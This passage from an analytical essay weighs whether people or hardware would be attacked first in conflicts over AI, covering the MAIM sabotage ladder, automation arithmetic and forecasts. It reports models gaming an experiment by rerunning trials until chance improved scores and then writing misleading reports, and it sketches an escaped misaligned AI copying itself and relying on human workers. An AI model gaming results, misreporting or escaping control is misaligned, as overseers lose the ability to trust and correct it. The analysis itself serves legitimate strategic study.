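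Frazier is less careful with history and law. He wrongly calls Yahya El-Meshad the leader of Iraq's nuclear programme. He also says Hays Parks concluded that killing key weapons scientists would break the limits on assassination, but Parks thought they could be lawful targets in wartime. This second mistake makes American engineers look safer under their own government's legal tradition than they are.

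### What high pay shows

Frazier's other evidence is about money. According to Altman, Meta offered many OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta also launched a $15 billion effort that brought in Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. Investors gave billions to Ilya Sutskever's start-up when it had shown the public little more than a sparse website.

A company might offer such sums to people it badly wants but could manage without. If a new model will earn $10 billion a year, or about $27 million a day, an engineer who gets it ready four days sooner is worth roughly $110 million to the company. A bonus of $100 million could therefore make sense for someone whose death would delay the model by less than a week.

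If Meta was willing to pay that much to many people at one company, it presumably thought several of them could do the work it needed. It may also have been paying partly to take them away from OpenAI. Most of the $15 billion bought a large stake in Wang's company, so Meta wasn't paying for his skill alone.

Departures are a better test than pay of whether a researcher is irreplaceable. Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, both left in 2024 to start their own companies, and OpenAI kept releasing leading models. A resignation is less disruptive than a killing, because the person can hand over work first and still answer colleagues' questions. Even so, if either of them had been irreplaceable, OpenAI should have struggled badly. Altman's return within days of his dismissal in 2023, which Frazier cites as a sign of unique value, shows how much his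 staff wanted him as their leader but is little evidence of whether anyone else could have built the models.

Pay can also understate how hard an employee is to replace. Other companies will bid for skills they can use, such as a talent for designing training methods, but they have no reason to bid for a detailed memory of how one company's systems fit together, which may be what that company can't replace quickly. The American study of inventors' deaths supports this. An enemy who drew up a list from published salaries could easily miss the modestly paid engineer who keeps old but essential software running.

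Frazier argues that a successful attack on a handful of experts might make others stay at home, leave the field or move to a country that protected them better. Whether they do depends on how frightened they are, and high pay makes it easier for them to quit. His argument does not require every expert to be irreplaceable.

### Protection and what it costs

AI companies already control who enters their buildings and check the backgrounds of new staff. In 2025, OpenAI advertised for an "executive protection operator". After Iran's threat in 2026, technology firms as far away as the United States tightened security, according to Semafor's *Jittery tech firms boost security on Iran threats* (2026). Its source, HiveWatch, sells security software and benefits from such fears, but HiveWatch's chief executive admitted that "there's only so much physical security you can add to stop a rocket".

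Guards work better against a man with a petrol bomb, but they may divert him to someone easier to reach, such as a researcher on an open campus. Frazier also worries about this gap in protection, because small start-ups and little-known experts often can't afford the security Altman has.

Frazier's most ambitious proposal is a voluntary programme modelled on witness protection, with help to move to a safer city. He puts the cost of witness protection at a little over $80,000 per person a year. For 200 people that would be about $16 million a year, much less than one of the reported signing bonuses. But a well-known researcher who keeps publishing would cost more to protect than a witness in hiding, because the researcher would need guards around the clock. Moving experts to the same few cities would save money, but Frazier concedes it would also make them easier to find.

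He also suggests subsidies for companies that protect their staff, and a channel for senior staff to report foreign trips, worrying messages and suspicious behaviour to federal agencies. The channel is the cheapest of these ideas and probably the most useful, because an intelligence service may know of a plot that a company's guards could never discover. It would also give the government a record of where important researchers go and what worries them.

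Frazier sees the danger in that and cites Nikolai Vavilov, a Soviet plant geneticist who travelled the world to learn how to grow more food. His own government did more harm to his work than any foreign enemy did. It opened a file on him in 1929 because it suspected him of conspiring with its opponents, and arrested him on an expedition in 1940.

China reportedly relies more on controlling its AI researchers than on guarding them. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, for fear that they might reveal secrets or that the Americans might detain them. Frazier's idea about the 50 DeepSeek researchers shows that the fear of detention was not absurd. But travel limits also cut researchers off from colleagues and better jobs abroad, and a government that wants to keep its experts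 has little reason to lift the limits once the danger has passed.

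## Whether an AI faction's human experts would be attacked first

An AI faction is any side that depends on a particular AI system in a conflict. It could be a state racing a rival to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. It could also be a misaligned AI system, one with goals its makers did not intend, that is fighting another such system and still relies on people to keep it running. Nobody has fought either kind of war, so all claims about who would be attacked first are conjecture, though some have better evidence than others.

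In a race between states, an attacker would probably target the machines before the people. The experts would be most at risk in the period just before AI can do their work, because by then AI has sped up everything else and their work limits the project's pace.

Even then, the experts might not be the first to die. A missile aimed at a data centre can kill technicians and guards who were not the intended targets. The experts could still be the first people an enemy deliberately attacks, perhaps after weeks of cyberattacks that hurt nobody.

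### Which people a faction depends on

How soon a faction would feel the loss of its people depends on what they do. The times in this table are guesses.

| People | What stops without them | When the loss would show |
|---|---|---|
| Power-station and grid operators | Electricity for the computers | Hours or days |
| Data-centre technicians | Repairs to chips, cooling and networks | Days or weeks |
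| Engineers who maintain the model in use | Fixes when software fails or an enemy adapts | Days, or whenever something breaks |
| Researchers | Better models | Weeks or months |
| Chip designers and factory engineers | New generations of chips | A year or more |

The experts an AI faction would miss soonest are mostly the easiest to replace. Grid operators, for example, work at every power company. Researchers are harder to replace, but a model that is already running would keep running without them. The engineers who maintain the model may be the exception, because the faction could need them within days and have only a few who know the system.

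"Researcher" also covers many different jobs. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, has made what it calls a first attempt at dividing AI research into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rating each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. A researcher whose tasks all scored 5 would be a poor target, because AI could already do the work.

### The MAIM ladder

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the best-known account of how states might attack each other's AI projects. It argues that a state close to a monopoly on superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival whether or not it kept control of the AI. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and a state that expected this would hold back. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction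 of the nuclear age. It says it is describing a form of deterrence, not calling for attacks.

The greatest worry in "Superintelligence Strategy" is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does all the research needed to build better AI. The paper considers a scenario with 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

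Their example of an escalation ladder has five rungs:

1. Spying on a developer's communications, buildings and staff devices.
2. Covert sabotage, such as stealing the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or secretly spoiling its training.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including attacks on many data centres or threats against things unrelated to AI.

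Hendrycks and colleagues think that physical attacks are probably unnecessary because cyberattacks would do enough.

The ladder does not include killing researchers. It involves people only in that spies might collect information about scientists' professional activities and "extorted insiders" might tamper with a model or its training data. Extortion involves a threat, so it arguably counts as scientist targeting under Jordan and Whitlark's definition, but it works only if the insider stays alive and keeps the job.

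The main published exchange about MAIM does not discuss killing people either. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney) and *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) criticise MAIM and discuss data centres, cyberattacks and spying. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares MAIM to America's "ongoing" preemption of Iran's nuclear programme. It came three months after Israel's strikes on Iranian scientists but does not mention the killings.

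This omission is little evidence of what governments would do, but it leaves a gap in the ladder, which is supposed to prevent misunderstandings. One government might see a covert murder as milder than a missile strike because it kills one person and destroys nothing, while the victim's government might see it as worse than any attack on a building. Unless the two had discussed it beforehand, neither would know how the other would respond.

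### Why hardware comes first in MAIM

Hendrycks and colleagues treat AI chips much as arms controllers treat uranium. Leading AI companies spend far more on computing than on researchers, and the computing used to train a model correlates at over 95% with its scores on standard tests. Chips are also physical objects that an enemy can find and destroy, while an algorithm can exist in many places at once.

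The biggest data centres are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily, and burying one would make construction take three to five times as long. Nobody can currently defend one on the surface against hypersonic missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja add that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Covert sabotage of a training run also carries less diplomatic risk than a murder, because training often fails on its own and the victim may not suspect an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to be in remote places so that cities are not endangered if states use missiles against them. Attacks on researchers would bring violence into cities, where most researchers live.

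Machines are probably also better targets for deterrence than people. A state can threaten to wreck a data centre if its owner starts a recursion, and leave it alone otherwise. People threatened with assassination would go into hiding, and the attacker could not undo a mistaken killing.

The correlation between computing and test scores is weaker evidence than it looks. Researchers worked on all of the models, and the companies that bought the most chips could usually hire good people too. We can't tell from the correlation how a project with plenty of chips would do after losing half its staff.

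### What MAIM's critics doubt

Arnold thinks MAIM relies too much on watching chips and data centres, because progress can also come from new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data. DeepSeek, for example, built its R1 model for much less than American frontier models cost. Arnold wants intelligence agencies to track talent as well. If ideas matter that much, so do the people who have them, though Arnold does not suggest attacking those people.

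But an attacker would find it hard to know whose ideas matter. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, some at several sites. A state could miss a breakthrough, or mistake an ordinary cloud-computing project for a bid for superintelligence and attack it.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that attacks on hardware would work for long. A state can rebuild a data centre or move training elsewhere, and a rival can stay close behind by stealing the weights. They also think fear of escalation would make threats of such attacks less believable. In 2018, for example, the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. And AI has no equivalent of a missile launch, so a state that advances in small steps may never cross an obvious line.

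RAND analysts led by Iskander Rehman, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state that gives up its project under threat loses about as much as one whose project an enemy sabotages, so it may as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat still makes the state spend money on defences, and could push it towards less dangerous methods than a recursion. They also think vague limits can deter, since no rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack even though nobody has said exactly what the response would be.

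Most of these objections also apply to attacks on people. A state that killed a nuclear-armed rival's researchers would also risk escalation, and would be no better at recognising a breakthrough. Rebuilding is different, because the rival could buy new chips much faster than it could replace experienced researchers.

### Arguments for attacking people first

The basic case for attacking experts is familiar from nuclear programmes. The experts are few, most have little protection, and some of what they know is tacit. Chips, by contrast, are arriving faster all the time. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the amount of new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months.

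If a country's stock of chips had been growing at that rate and an attack destroyed half of it, planned deliveries would restore the stock to its old size in roughly five months. The weapons designers that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe needed five years to become useful. AI researchers probably learn faster because they can run experiments every day, but losing a whole team could still set the country back for longer than losing half its chips.

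The calculation depends on chip factories and shipping surviving the war, which they might not. It also applies better to some countries than to others. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. China would find it harder to replace lost chips, especially under American export controls.

Surprise gives an attacker that intends to kill experts another reason to do it at the start of a war, as Israel did in June 2025. Once a war is under way, experts can scatter and governments can guard them. The German engineers who reached their shelters at Peenemünde are a small-scale example. The owner of a data centre can't hide it, but can copy its software elsewhere.

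Frazier adds that a strike on the leaders of AI start-ups could derail their contracts with the American military and disrupt the wider economy. But he points out that nuclear scientists usually work for a state on weapons alone, whereas most AI experts work for private companies on both civilian and military products. An attacker would find it harder to present killing AI experts as counterproliferation.

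### Arguments for attacking hardware first

If an enemy kills everyone who built an AI faction's model, the faction can still run the trained weights on any suitable computers it controls. Killing them before training would have done more damage, because the work then depended on knowledge that only they had.

An attacker would have little reason to target AI researchers in a short war. Suppose two countries fight for three weeks and each uses AI to plan attacks and run air defences. Delaying models that would have been ready in six months would not change the result, but a power cut at the right data centre might. An attacker would choose researchers over machines only if it expected a long conflict or wanted to hold back the other side in peacetime.

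Because an AI can be copied, attacking its hardware is also less decisive than it seems. When Iran damaged Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, most customers could move their work elsewhere. To disable a faction's AI, an attacker would have to destroy or cut off enough computers to leave the remaining copies nowhere to run. This makes power supplies and networks better targets than single buildings, but it gives no reason to attack people first.

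Experts may also be more useful alive, as the Allied and Soviet teams that captured German scientists in 1945 evidently thought. Killing an AI researcher only weakens the project they work on, while recruiting them also strengthens the recruiter's project and brings it information about its rival. Recruiting is also much easier in AI than it was in Iran's weapons programme, because AI researchers often change companies and countries anyway.

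Hendrycks and colleagues recommend easier immigration for AI scientists and cite a survey in which 60% of non-citizens with AI doctorates in the United States reported serious immigration difficulties. They also write that in most American AI companies, at least 10% of the researchers are Chinese nationals. Unlike Israel's attacks in Tehran, a Chinese attack on such a company's staff would probably kill the attacker's own citizens, including some whom China might have persuaded to come home.

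### How automation changes the value of people

The balance between these arguments depends on how much of the research AI does. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 50 days of work done by people and 50 by computers. If an attack removes half the people, the survivors need 100 days to do the human part, so the project takes 150 days and its pace falls to 67% of what it was.

Now suppose that better AI does the computers' half ten times faster. The project takes 55 days, of which 50 are human work. The same loss again adds 50 days, but this time the pace falls to 52%. If *h* is the number of days of human work and *m* the number of days of machine work, then

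$$\text{pace after losing half the people} = \frac{h+m}{2h+m}$$

The table extends the example to compare losing half the people with losing half the chips, which doubles the machine time instead.

| Stage | Human days | Machine days | Pace after losing half the people | Pace after losing half the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 50 | 67% | 67% |
| AI speeds up the machine half tenfold | 50 | 5 | 52% | 92% |
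| AI also takes over nine-tenths of the human work | 5 | 9.5 | 74% | 60% |
| AI does everything | 0 | 10 | 100% | 50% |

Partial automation can thus make the remaining people more valuable targets, but full automation makes them worthless as targets, at least to anyone trying to slow the research. Chips become more important as automation increases, and by the last stage they are the only targets that matter.

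The numbers are invented, and the example is too simple. AI can't make every experiment run ten times faster, so losing chips in the second stage would hurt more than the table shows. A project may also have more people than it needs, or survivors who can't do the dead researchers' jobs.

Hendrycks and Khoja treat a recursion as a clear reason to disrupt a rival's project. But in a recursion, AI does all the research, so killing researchers then would achieve almost nothing. A state that wanted to slow a project by attacking its people would have to act earlier, when it had much weaker evidence that the project was dangerous.

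### How close AI is to replacing researchers

AI already speeds up research a good deal. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively credited AI with 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

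If AI accounts for four-fifths of a doubling, it has made Anthropic about 1.8 times as fast. This is about the same speed-up as in the second row of the table, where the project shrinks from 100 days to 55. The match is a coincidence and doesn't show that people still do half of Anthropic's research, but a speed-up of that size leaves plenty of room for human bottlenecks.

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether models could do without people altogether. It asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way of training a model after its initial training (Owen and Bye, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026). Each had 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen that method.

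After Epoch adjusted for its slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then wrote misleading reports, so people had to check everything. Newer models that had probably learned about the human method in training did better but still could not match it. Owen and Bye conclude that AI has trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out.

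This was one task, and Owen and Bye stress how fast models are improving. But other tests also show that people still matter. METR (2026) judged in June that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* finds in two case studies that AI agents make progress mainly where success is easy to check. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best model scored 65% on average on tasks from Epoch staff's regular work.

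Forecasts of when AI will replace researchers vary widely. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He cites Anthropic's own figure that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research work, up from under 1% in February. He also argues that patient search through well-defined problems works well in AI research, as it does in mathematics, where AI has made rapid progress. However, a computer can check many proofs with little computation, whereas checking a new training method can take thousands of hours of computing.

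In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more capable than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nothing slows AI down.

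These dates limit how long an assassination could delay research. If AI will be able to do a researcher's job in 18 months, killing that researcher can't delay the work by much more than 18 months, however long a human successor would need to train. The delay could be longer if the researcher is helping to build that AI, because the death might postpone the automation too. If Patel is right, the period when a few researchers are both essential and hard to replace may last only a year or two. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040, which would leave these researchers at risk for much longer.

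### Rival AI systems that still need people

A misaligned AI that could do its own research would have little use for human researchers, but it would still need people to repair its computers and keep the electricity on. When it could replace those workers is much harder to predict than when it could replace researchers, because their work requires capable robots as well as intelligence.

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an escaped AI that takes over humanoid robots, defeats those who resist it and then gradually rebuilds the infrastructure it needs. They call the scenario simplified and don't estimate whether the AI's computers would last that long. Erdil expects that by next year AI will control robots that do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. Replacing a transformer or running a chip factory is still far beyond that level of skill.

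Without people, a data centre might decline slowly or stop at once. If 1% of its working chips failed each month and nobody replaced them, 89% would still work after a year and 55% after five years. But a burst cooling pipe or a long power cut could shut it down on the first day. The AI's need for people therefore depends less on average wear than on the first serious fault that robots can't fix.

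In a war between two such systems, technicians and power workers would be more useful to the AI than its former researchers, but that does not make them good targets. There are many of them, the AI could hire more, and an enemy could stop their work by cutting the power line instead. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect an escaped AI to copy itself to scattered data centres, so if it lost the workers at one site, it might lose only that site.

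An enemy might do better to win the workers over than to attack them. Many might not know that they were working for a misaligned AI, and proof of it could persuade them to switch the machines off. Hendrycks and colleagues warn, however, that an economy could become so dependent on AI that people would lose their livelihoods if it were stopped, and some workers would keep it running for that reason.

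The AI's original researchers would be even more useful as defectors, since they would know more than most people about how to retrain it or shut it down. An enemy would have good reason to keep them alive, and they might have more to fear from the AI they built than from the enemy.
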